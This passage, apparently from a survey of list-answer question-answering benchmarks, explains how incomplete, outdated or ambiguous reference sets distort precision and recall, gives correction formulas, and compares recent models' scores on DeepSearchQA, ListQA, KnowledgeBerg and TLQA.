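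The table shows how the additions changed the scores, in percent, of two kinds of system from 2022. The joint reader reads 50 passages together and writes one list of answers. The separate reader reads 200 passages one at a time and combines the answers. Amouyal and colleagues trained each system twice, once on QAMPARI alone and once on QAMPARI plus a second dataset of single-answer questions.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
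|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reader, QAMPARI only | 34.6 → 40.6 | 20.5 → 23.3 | 24.3 → 27.8 |
| Joint reader, both datasets | 37.0 → 42.9 | 22.8 → 25.7 | 26.8 → 30.6 |
| Separate reader, QAMPARI only | 28.9 → 33.6 | 45.1 → 42.7 | 30.7 → 32.8 |
| Separate reader, both datasets | 27.9 → 33.1 | 49.3 → 47.1 | 30.7 → 33.2 |

Precision rose by about five or six points for every system. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that the original test set is safe to use, because the ranking of the systems stayed the same. But with both datasets, the separate reader's lead in F1 shrank from 3.9 points to 2.6, so systems with closer scores could have changed rank.

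In *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, Shao and Huang (2021) read 25 of their system's AmbigQA answers that the scoring had counted as wrong. Only five were actually wrong. Thirteen (52%) were reference answers in different words, which the matching had failed to recognize, and seven (28%) were correct answers that the annotators had missed. The sample is small, so the true share of missed answers could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%. A high share would be unsurprising, because AmbigQA's annotators often found different answers to the same question.

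Missing answers may also have harmed the system's training. The system uses a model to accept or reject candidate answers. Shao and Huang examined 25 reference answers that this model had rejected and found that the text it was given contained straightforward evidence for 76% of them. They suspect the model became too strict because some valid answers counted as wrong in its training data.

Chen and colleagues, whose work on QAMPARI and RoMQA came up in the previous section, classified 100 supposedly wrong answers from each dataset:

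| Verdict after a manual check | QAMPARI | RoMQA |
|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 38% | 52% |
| Correct but missing from the reference set | 12% | 26% |
| Same as a reference answer | 13% | 6% |
| Less specific than a reference answer | 5% | 7% |
| More specific than a reference answer | 32% | 9% |

They attribute 55% of the errors across both samples to poor annotation, with 62% on QAMPARI and 48% on RoMQA. Missing answers account for a smaller part. The largest group on QAMPARI is answers such as "iPhone 15" where the reference set has "iPhone", and a longer reference list wouldn't necessarily fix these.

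A single database query can miss answers that are in the database. Vakulenko, Fernandez Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Message Passing for Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, examined 206 questions that their system appeared to get wrong. Half of the errors came from an incomplete reference set or inconsistencies in the database. One question asked how many royals are buried in Rome. The reference answer was Augustus alone, because the query looked for people whose burial place was "Rome". It missed Margherita of Savoy, whose burial place in the database is the Pantheon, a building in Rome.

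### Correcting precision and recall

If an evaluator knows how many of the supposedly wrong answers are right, correcting precision is simple. Suppose a model gives s distinct answers with a measured precision of P. Then P × s answers count as right and (1 − P) × s count as wrong. If a share u of the second group is in fact right, the true number of right answers is P × s + u × (1 − P) × s. Dividing by s gives:

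true precision = P + (1 − P) × u

With P = 0.40 and Shao and Huang's u = 0.28, true precision is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.568. The plausible range for u is 14% to 48%, which puts true precision between about 0.49 and 0.69, so a correction based on 25 answers is very rough.

*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that fit this formula. Models extracted facts from documents, and the reference labels came from a dataset that other researchers had already relabeled once. Even so, the documents supported 20.5% of the facts from Qwen3.5-27B that were counted as wrong, and 15.8% of those from GPT-4.1. Counting these facts as right raises precision from 0.421 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.307 to 0.42 for GPT-4.1.

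The formula assumes that every answer counted as right really is right. If a share w of those answers is wrong, the first term becomes P × (1 − w). With w = 0.05 in the example, corrected precision is 0.548 instead of 0.568.

A value of u measured on one model can't safely be applied to another. Suppose the reference set contains a share c of all the correct answers, and a model is just as likely to give a missing answer as a listed one. Measured precision is then:

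P = c × true precision

If the reference set contains a fraction c = 0.8 of the valid answers, even a perfect response has an expected precision of only 0.8. A strong model with a true precision of 0.95 scores 0.76, and a weak one with 0.50 scores 0.40, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.45 to 0.36. Of the strong model's answers that are counted as wrong, 79% are right, compared with only 17% of the weak model's. Assuming the weak model's 17% when correcting the strong model's score would raise it only to 0.80, far below its true precision of 0.95.

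The ExtendedSet results are close to what this simple model predicts. Precision rose by 16–19% of its original value for all four systems, which implies that the original sets held about 85% of the correct answers. Counting the additions suggests a similar share, four fifths.

Recall changes too, because a longer reference set gives the model more to find. Suppose the set has n answers, of which the response contains h. An evaluator adds m missing answers, of which the response contains a:

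new recall = (h + a) / (n + m)

Adding answers to the reference set raises recall only if the response contains a larger share of the added answers than of the original ones. If a response has six of the ten original answers and one of four added answers, recall falls from 0.60 to 7/14 = 0.50, even though precision rises. In ExtendedSet, recall rose for the joint readers and fell for the separate readers.

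These changes in recall were smaller than the changes in precision. If the listed answers are a fair sample of all correct answers, recall on the sample is a reasonable estimate of recall on the full set, while precision is always too low. Vakulenko and colleagues similarly considered their own benchmark's answers usable as a starting point for estimating recall, but not reliable for precision.

An incomplete reference set can be a biased sample of the correct answers, because databases and tables tend to record well-known answers first. Models are most likely to give those answers, so recall on the set is probably too high. An evaluator can also bias recall by adding only the correct answers that the tested model gave. In the example with six of ten answers, this would add one answer and raise recall from 0.60 to 7/11, or 0.64, when it should fall to 0.50.

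### Answers that go out of date

A complete reference set can become incomplete or wrong as the world changes. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) gives an example from WebQSP, a dataset of questions answered from a database. The dataset's reference answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite an estimate that 24–64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular factual datasets have outdated reference answers, and they say this inflates scores. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), the source of the estimate, found that outdated reference answers can also lower scores. Newer models were more likely to lose credit for correct answers because they more often gave current ones. If the reference answer still names Humala as president of Peru, a model that answers "Humala" gets the point and one that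 names the current president does not. Comparisons over time can therefore understate progress.

Reference lists go out of date in two ways. An answer can stop being true, as when a member leaves a committee, or a new answer can become true, as when an author publishes another book. The longer the list, the more likely it is that at least one entry has changed.

Including a date in the question, as ListQA does, prevents most of these problems. The answers to "Which senior teams had Messi played for by the end of 2022?" will always be Argentina, Barcelona and Paris Saint-Germain. ListQA's annotators checked that its answers were correct as of 31 December 2024. Many DeepSearchQA questions also name a fixed source, such as World Bank data from 2023.

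Even when a question specifies a date, the records for that period can change. Statistical agencies revise old figures, and Gupta and colleagues warn that a DeepSearchQA answer can become outdated if a website changes or disappears. Saving a copy of each source would at least let an evaluator tell whether a figure was revised later or the reference answer was wrong from the start.

Dated questions also can't test whether a model's answers are up to date. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding live questions for this, such as one about the current members of a UK parliamentary committee. To score these, an evaluator could store a start and end date with each reference answer. A program could then find the correct set for the day the model responded, and old responses would keep their original scores.

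### Pooling answers from several systems

In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) pooled answers, much as the TREC assessors did, for 100 questions generated from Wikipedia's categories. One is a request for action comedy films from Taiwan or comedy films about martial arts from China. While analyzing errors, they noticed that some reference answers had no clear support and that some answers counted as wrong were right.

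They corrected the sets in three steps:

1. **Pool.** For each question, they gathered the original reference answers and the answers from every system they were testing.
2. **Judge.** They labeled each answer as a match, debatable or not a match.
3. **Score.** They removed debatable answers from both the reference set and the responses, then computed precision, recall and F1 as usual.

This pooling method also removes wrong reference answers, unlike a search only for additions. But it finds a missing answer only if at least one system gave it. Most of the systems used Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they probably missed some of the same answers. This is less of a problem here because the collection contained only 328 possible answers. On the open web, a pool needs answers from several developers' models and some found by people.

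Scales and colleagues also judged the answers themselves, although they were developing some of the systems. Evaluators in this position should hide which system gave each answer so that they can't favor their own.

A pool can also put later models at a disadvantage. A new model may give correct answers that no earlier system found, and these count as wrong until someone judges them. After adding these answers to the reference set, the evaluator has to rescore the earlier models so that all the scores use the same set.

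The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many answers both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the first search finds a correct answers, the second finds b, and k of them are the same, then:

estimated total = a × b / k

Suppose one search finds 12 answers, another finds 10, and 8 are in both. The estimated total is 15, and the searches found 14 between them, so about one is missing. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every answer is equally easy to find. But both searches tend to find the famous answers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is therefore more useful for flagging an incomplete set than for confirming that a set is complete.

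### Checking unmatched answers against sources

An evaluator can instead check each answer that isn't in the reference set as it comes up. A search collects relevant passages, and a person or a judge model decides whether the passages support the answer. This works for new models and doesn't require a pool.

Most unmatched answers are wrong, however, so even a fairly accurate checker can add many errors to the reference set. Suppose 12 of 100 unmatched answers are right, as in Chen and colleagues' QAMPARI sample, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It would accept about 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so nearly half of the additions would be mistakes. A person should therefore confirm additions before they become permanent.

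A checker can also reject right answers because the search didn't find enough evidence for them. Chen and colleagues' system checks its answers before giving them, and the researchers read 100 correct answers per dataset that this step had removed. Insufficient evidence caused 83% of these rejections on QAMPARI and 73% on RoMQA, while the checker misjudged adequate evidence in 12% and 26%.

Three verdicts are therefore safer: supported, contradicted and unresolved. The evaluator can then report two values for precision, one that counts unresolved answers as wrong and one that counts them as right. Lin and colleagues did this for extracted facts about people or things that they couldn't match to any in the reference data. Claude Sonnet 5's precision was between 0.461 and 0.588, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, when prompted to reason first, was between 0.414 and 0.603. Which model was more precise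 depends on how many of each model's unresolved facts were right.

Checking every answer may be too much work for a large benchmark. A smaller task is to check a random sample of each model's unmatched answers and use the result as u in the formula above. If u is around 0.2, about 250 answers are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. This corrects the average precision but not the scores on individual questions.

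### Who decides whether Barcelona B counts?

More evidence can't settle every dispute about a reference set. Lionel Messi played for Barcelona's reserve teams, Barcelona B and Barcelona C, as a teenager. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether those teams belong in the answer to "Which teams has Lionel Messi played for?" The table shows how including the reserve teams in the reference set changes the F1 of two responses. The first names Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami, and the second names those three and Barcelona B.

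| Reference set | F1 without Barcelona B | F1 with Barcelona B |
|---|---|---|
| Original four teams | 0.857 | 0.75 |
| Four teams and Barcelona B | 0.75 | 0.889 |
| Four teams, Barcelona B and Barcelona C | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| Four teams, with reserve teams removed before scoring | 0.857 | 0.857 |

The first response wins with the original reference set but loses once the evaluator adds Barcelona B. Taken literally, the question includes reserve teams such as Barcelona B, which Messi played for. But most people who ask it probably want only the senior teams.

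The person who wrote a question about a footballer's teams is in the best position to decide whether reserve teams count, because they know what they meant and can change the wording to "senior teams". When questions are generated from a database, the decision often falls by default to whoever entered the data, and one footballer's entry may include reserve teams while another's doesn't. An evaluator should therefore set one rule for all footballers before seeing any responses, so that the choice can't favor a particular model.

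When a rewrite isn't possible, the evaluator can mark some answers as core and others as optional. Gupta and colleagues propose a similar distinction as a future extension of DeepSearchQA, in which "core" answers would earn more credit than "peripheral" ones. The simplest version is the rule that Scales and colleagues use for debatable answers, which neither raise nor lower a response's score. The last row of the table applies this rule to reserve teams.

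A drawback of this rule is that a response could name every reserve and youth team Messi ever played for without losing precision, even if the person asking wanted a short list. People may also disagree about which answers are core and which are optional. One way to decide is to ask several annotators for complete lists, treat answers that most of them include as core, and treat the rest as optional once someone has confirmed that they are true.

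An evaluator can also score every model twice, counting the optional answers as required the first time and as wrong the second. If the ranking changes, the result depends on a definition that the question left open, and the evaluator should report both scores.

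## What list scores show about current models

Current models are good at compiling lists from the web and much worse at recalling them from memory. Experiments that give a model the same questions with and without a source show this most clearly. Scores from separate benchmarks show the same pattern but are harder to compare.

### Lists compiled by searching the web

The newest results are on DeepSearchQA, whose 900 tasks take several steps of research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 94.2%, and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 94.4%, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in the newsletter thezvi. The 0.2-point gap is equivalent to fewer than two tasks, so the two models are effectively tied. When Gupta and colleagues published the benchmark in January 2026, the best score was 81.9%.

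The January results are still useful because they show how the systems failed. All figures are percentages, and responses in the "some missing" column may also contain wrong answers.

| System | F1 | Fully correct | Complete, with extras | Some missing | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9 | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 79.0 | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
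| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.9 | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.2 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 50.7 |

Even the leading agent gave an imperfect response to one task in three. It left out answers slightly more often than it added wrong ones to a complete list. Its overall F1 implies that its partly right responses had an average F1 of about 0.66. Its share of fully correct responses was not measurably better than GPT-5 Pro's, given a margin of error of about three points for each. Its F1 was higher mainly because fewer of its responses were entirely wrong.

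Some failures came after the model had found relevant information. One task asked for the codes of US airports whose punctuality ranking had improved. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to have the data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, kept searching and got part of the answer. Another task asked which botanists with papers in the Sherardian Library had never held a particular professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the botanists with papers there but didn't remove those who had held the post.

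Repeated attempts raised the share of fully correct responses from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. Assuming a task counts as solved when any attempt is fully correct, two attempts would solve about 89% of the tasks if failures were random. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that the same tasks kept failing, either because they are hard or because their reference answers are wrong. To benefit from eight attempts, a user would also have to know which one to trust.

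For the newer Claude models, F1 alone doesn't give the share of fully correct responses. If their imperfect responses also had an average F1 of 0.66, that share would be about 83%. It would be lower if the errors were smaller but spread across more responses.

### How the test set-up affects search scores

It would be a mistake to read the rise from 40.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 94.4% for Mythos Preview as pure progress in the models. Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, a guide from Anthropic, warns that outside evaluations often produce lower scores because of how they configure the search program. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, but the guide describes specific ways to lose points:

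- A long search can fill the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The software then replaces the history with a summary. If the summary omits the original question, the model may ask the user to repeat it, which scores zero.
- A search tool that reaches its usage limit doesn't stop the run with an error. The model simply finds less.
- A judge that reads the model's planning notes along with its answer makes more mistakes in both directions.

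A single question can require more than 50 page visits. To save space, the model in Li's set-up writes short programs that search and read pages, and only their printed output enters its context. Anthropic also uses a different judge from Gupta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The January results suggest that the set-up affected scores. Gupta and colleagues conclude that performance collapses below a certain model size or amount of computation, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 43.0%. But Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest current model at the time, scored lower. Half of its responses contained no correct answer, so a poor match between the model and the search program is at least as plausible an explanation as a lack of ability.

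### Lists recalled from memory

For ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models without web access on 9,045 questions. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the models that answered without extended reasoning, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before answering, reached 60.7%. The table gives F1 in percent, with a dash where there is no result. For the last column, the models received the Wikipedia page that contains the answer and didn't use extended reasoning.

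| Model | From memory | From memory, with reasoning | With the source page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 60.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 56.4 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | – | 37.6 |

Reasoning raised the scores of all eight models tested with and without it, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. For the open models, better formatting may explain part of the gain, because their format scores rose by 13 to 38 points. It can't explain the gains of the closed models, whose formatting got worse. Relaxed-Recall, which doesn't depend on layout, rose from 40.2% to 43.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 37.8% to 43.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These increases are close to the gains in F1, so reasoning seems to help models recall facts.

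Gemini 3.1 Pro's strong result probably didn't come from more reasoning. It ran on a low reasoning setting and generated the least text of the four models whose reasoning the researchers could measure separately. Gemini 3 Flash, on a high setting, generated far more text and scored lower.

A memory test also measures how well a model can use what it has learned. Gemma 4 31B scored 9.1% before its developers trained it to follow instructions and 16.0% afterwards, although such training probably adds few facts about film awards or sports teams. Some of the difference comes from formatting, since 13.9% of responses contained no list before this training, compared with 2.0% afterwards. The earlier version had five worked examples in its prompt, which should have helped it.

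Models usually scored only one to three points lower on questions with four or more answers than on those with three. Scores fell much more when questions also asked for details. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on plain lists and 24.9% on lists with details.

Every model did better on facts that never change than on questions limited to certain years. Scores were highest for topics from the Americas and lowest for those from Africa and Asia. However, all the questions are in English, so the test can't separate knowledge of a region from the amount of English text about it. Since 78% of the questions concern the United States, the overall score mostly measures knowledge about that country.

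### Closed sets and lists with dates

Models also score low on lists that an authority has fixed. For KnowledgeBerg, Zhang and colleagues had 11 open models list the members of closed sets, and F1 ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 36.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. They didn't publish list scores for closed models.

Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.2%, below the 16.5% of Gemma 3 4B, an older and much smaller model, even though Qwen did best on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. The scoring may be responsible for this strange ranking. The program splits responses at every comma and line break, so a model that adds an explanation gets several wrong "answers" and a lower precision. Reporting precision and recall separately would help to test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't do so.

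Some reference sets are also hard to guess. One question asks which "important parts and terms" belong to the switch assemblies of Indian Railways. Its ten reference answers include "Bolts" and "Length of switch". A knowledgeable engineer could easily give a different list, so a low score on this question doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

The multiple-choice questions test whether a model can use the lists, for example to work out whether more parts of the digestive tract come before the stomach or after it. A model's F1 on a list had almost no correlation (0.002) with its accuracy on the questions based on that list. Giving the models the complete list helped little unless they were also asked to reason step by step. The list alone raised their average accuracy from 31.9% to 33.9%, step-by-step reasoning alone raised it to 34.1%, and the two together raised it to 46.8%.

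Dumitru, Venktesh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models*, add dates to the task. Their dataset, TLQA, has 1,655 questions about athletes' teams and politicians' positions, with an average of 8.6 answers each. A program generated the questions and answers from infoboxes, the summary tables on Wikipedia pages. The researchers score the names with F1. For each correctly named team or position, they compare the years in the reference (E) with the years in the response (R):

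temporal overlap = |E ∩ R| / |E|

temporal Jaccard = |E ∩ R| / |E ∪ R|

Only the Jaccard score penalizes extra years. One question asks which teams David Beckham played for between 2000 and 2010. The reference gives 2007–2010 for LA Galaxy, and the model answered 2007–2012. The overlap is 4/4 = 1, but the Jaccard score is 4/6 = 0.67. Beckham did play for LA Galaxy until 2012, and the reference stops at 2010 only because the question does, but Dumitru and colleagues treat the model's answer as an error in the dates.

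From memory, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 62.0%, a recall of 48.7% and an F1 of 52.5%, while Mistral 7B had an F1 of 36.6%. Both models are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Recall was lower than precision for both, which Dumitru and colleagues attribute mainly to gaps in what the models know. Another possible explanation is that the reference sets include youth clubs and national youth teams. A model that lists only a footballer's senior teams, as many people would, therefore loses recall, for example by omitting Barcelona B for Messi.

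### The same questions with a source

Giving models the source text shows how much of a low score comes from missing knowledge. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question and kept the layout rules, judge and reference answers the same. F1 rose by 34 to 65 points, far more than it did with reasoning. Gemma 4 31B went from 16.0% to 80.5% and overtook GPT-5.4 mini, which had scored 11 points higher when both answered from memory. A low score from memory therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well a model reads.

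Giving strong models the page also removed most of the extra difficulty of questions about details. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.0% on plain lists and 22.4% on detailed ones from memory, but 86.0% and 82.8% with the page. Ministral 3 3B still had a gap of 15 points with the page, so small models have trouble assembling the details even when they can read them.

The experiment also shows roughly how much faulty measurement could lower the memory scores. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 15.3 points short of a perfect score when it was given the page, and 65.4 points short when it answered from memory. The 15.3 points include the model's reading mistakes, format errors, the judge's mistakes, faulty reference answers and the 2% of questions for which the researchers couldn't find the page. Unless these problems are several times worse in the memory test, most of the 50.1-point difference must come from facts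 the model didn't recall.

A model given the page can copy names exactly as the reference writes them. It also sees which items the table includes, so it is less likely to give a correct answer that the table lacks. Both effects make the gain from the page look larger than the gap in the model's knowledge, but they would have to be very large to account for 50 points.

TLQA shows the same pattern and adds a test in which a program searches for the source. GPT-4o mini's F1 rose from 52.5% to 68.5% when it received the top three results of a keyword search, and to 93.4% when it received the right infobox. Finding the right page was therefore a bigger problem than reading it. Adding even one other person's infobox to the right one noticeably lowered Mistral 7B's scores, and infoboxes that resembled the right one lowered them more than random ones did.

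### Which differences are larger than the errors?

Judging errors in ListQA are small compared with most of these effects. For the three models that people also scored, the judge's scores were 1.4 to 2.8 points lower than theirs, and switching judges changed one model's score by up to 1.7 points.

| Comparison on ListQA | Gap in F1, in points | Larger than the judging error? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with and without the source page | 50.1 | yes |
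| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning | 22.8 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini with and without reasoning | 9.2 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with and without reasoning | 3.3 | slightly |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.5 | no |

The gain of 3.3 points is more trustworthy than its size suggests. A judge that is too strict with Claude's answers is probably too strict both times, so most of the error cancels out. Errors are less likely to cancel when comparing different models. Relaxed-Recall, which uses no judge, also rose by a similar amount.

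GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are best treated as tied. Their order reverses in the human-graded sample, where Claude leads by 2.5 points, but that lead is too small to show that Claude is better. If F1 varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.35, which is plausible for such scores, an average over 200 questions is uncertain by about five points either way. The full benchmark reduces this uncertainty to about 0.7 points but doesn't remove the difference between judges.

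Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is real but may be smaller than it looks. Claude Opus 4.6 was limited to 2,048 reasoning tokens and might have scored higher with more. GPT-5.4 was tested only without reasoning. If it gained as much from reasoning as GPT-5.4 mini did, it would score about 46%, still 15 points behind Gemini.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39.2% of the questions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe such scores as a complete failure to produce correctly formatted items, but format can't be the only cause. Only 22.6% of the model's responses had any format error, and 1.5% had no list. Even if every response with a format error had scored zero, at least 16.6% of all responses would have been correctly formatted but had no correct answer. A format error also often leaves the score well above zero. One response from another Qwen model added unwanted details to every item and got a format score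 of 0, but its F1 was still 0.89.

That response shows another way to score zero. The question asked which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won. The reference answer covers the 2022 film, but a 1930 film has the same title. Qwen 3.5 4B listed three awards in a perfect layout and scored zero. The 1930 film won two of them, best picture and best director. The model probably answered about that film, and the question doesn't give a year that would rule it out.

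Scores for ordered lists mix ordering errors with omissions. On questions that require a sequence, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 fell from 55.5% to 43.1% when each item had to be in the right position. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that models often give correct items in the wrong order. Some surely do, but the 12-point drop overstates the problem because scoring by position also penalizes omissions.

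On DeepSearchQA, the top models have only about six points left to gain. Wrong reference answers and judging errors could account for some of that gap, so small differences near the top mean little. The rise of more than 12 points since January is too large to dismiss as noise, but changes to the judge and set-up may have contributed.

### Why the benchmarks can't be compared directly

GPT-5.4 scored 36.5% on ListQA, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.9% on KnowledgeBerg. GPT-4o mini, an older model, scored 52.5% on TLQA. These scores can't be used to rank how much the models know, because the tests differ in almost every step.

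| Benchmark | Average reference list | Help for the model | How answers are matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListQA | 4.7 answers | told to give 3 to 10 items | word overlap, then a judge for each pair |
| KnowledgeBerg | 18.0 answers | none | identical names, then a judge for the rest |
| TLQA | 8.6 answers | worked examples | matching text, then similarity in meaning |
| DeepSearchQA | varies, with some single answers | web search | one judge for the whole response |

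The benchmarks also cover different subjects. A famous footballer's career appears on thousands of web pages, while a railway's list of switch parts may appear on very few. Unless the same models are tested on several benchmarks, we can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model, obscure facts or strict scoring. Scores also depend on how a model has to answer. Constrained decoding raised one model's F1 on YAGO-QA by almost 14 points.

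Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also be calculated differently. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reruns DeepSearchQA, keeping the model fixed and varying the search engine and the number of searches allowed. It gives credit only for fully correct responses. Under that rule, the leading agent in January would have scored 66.1% instead of 81.9% for the same responses.
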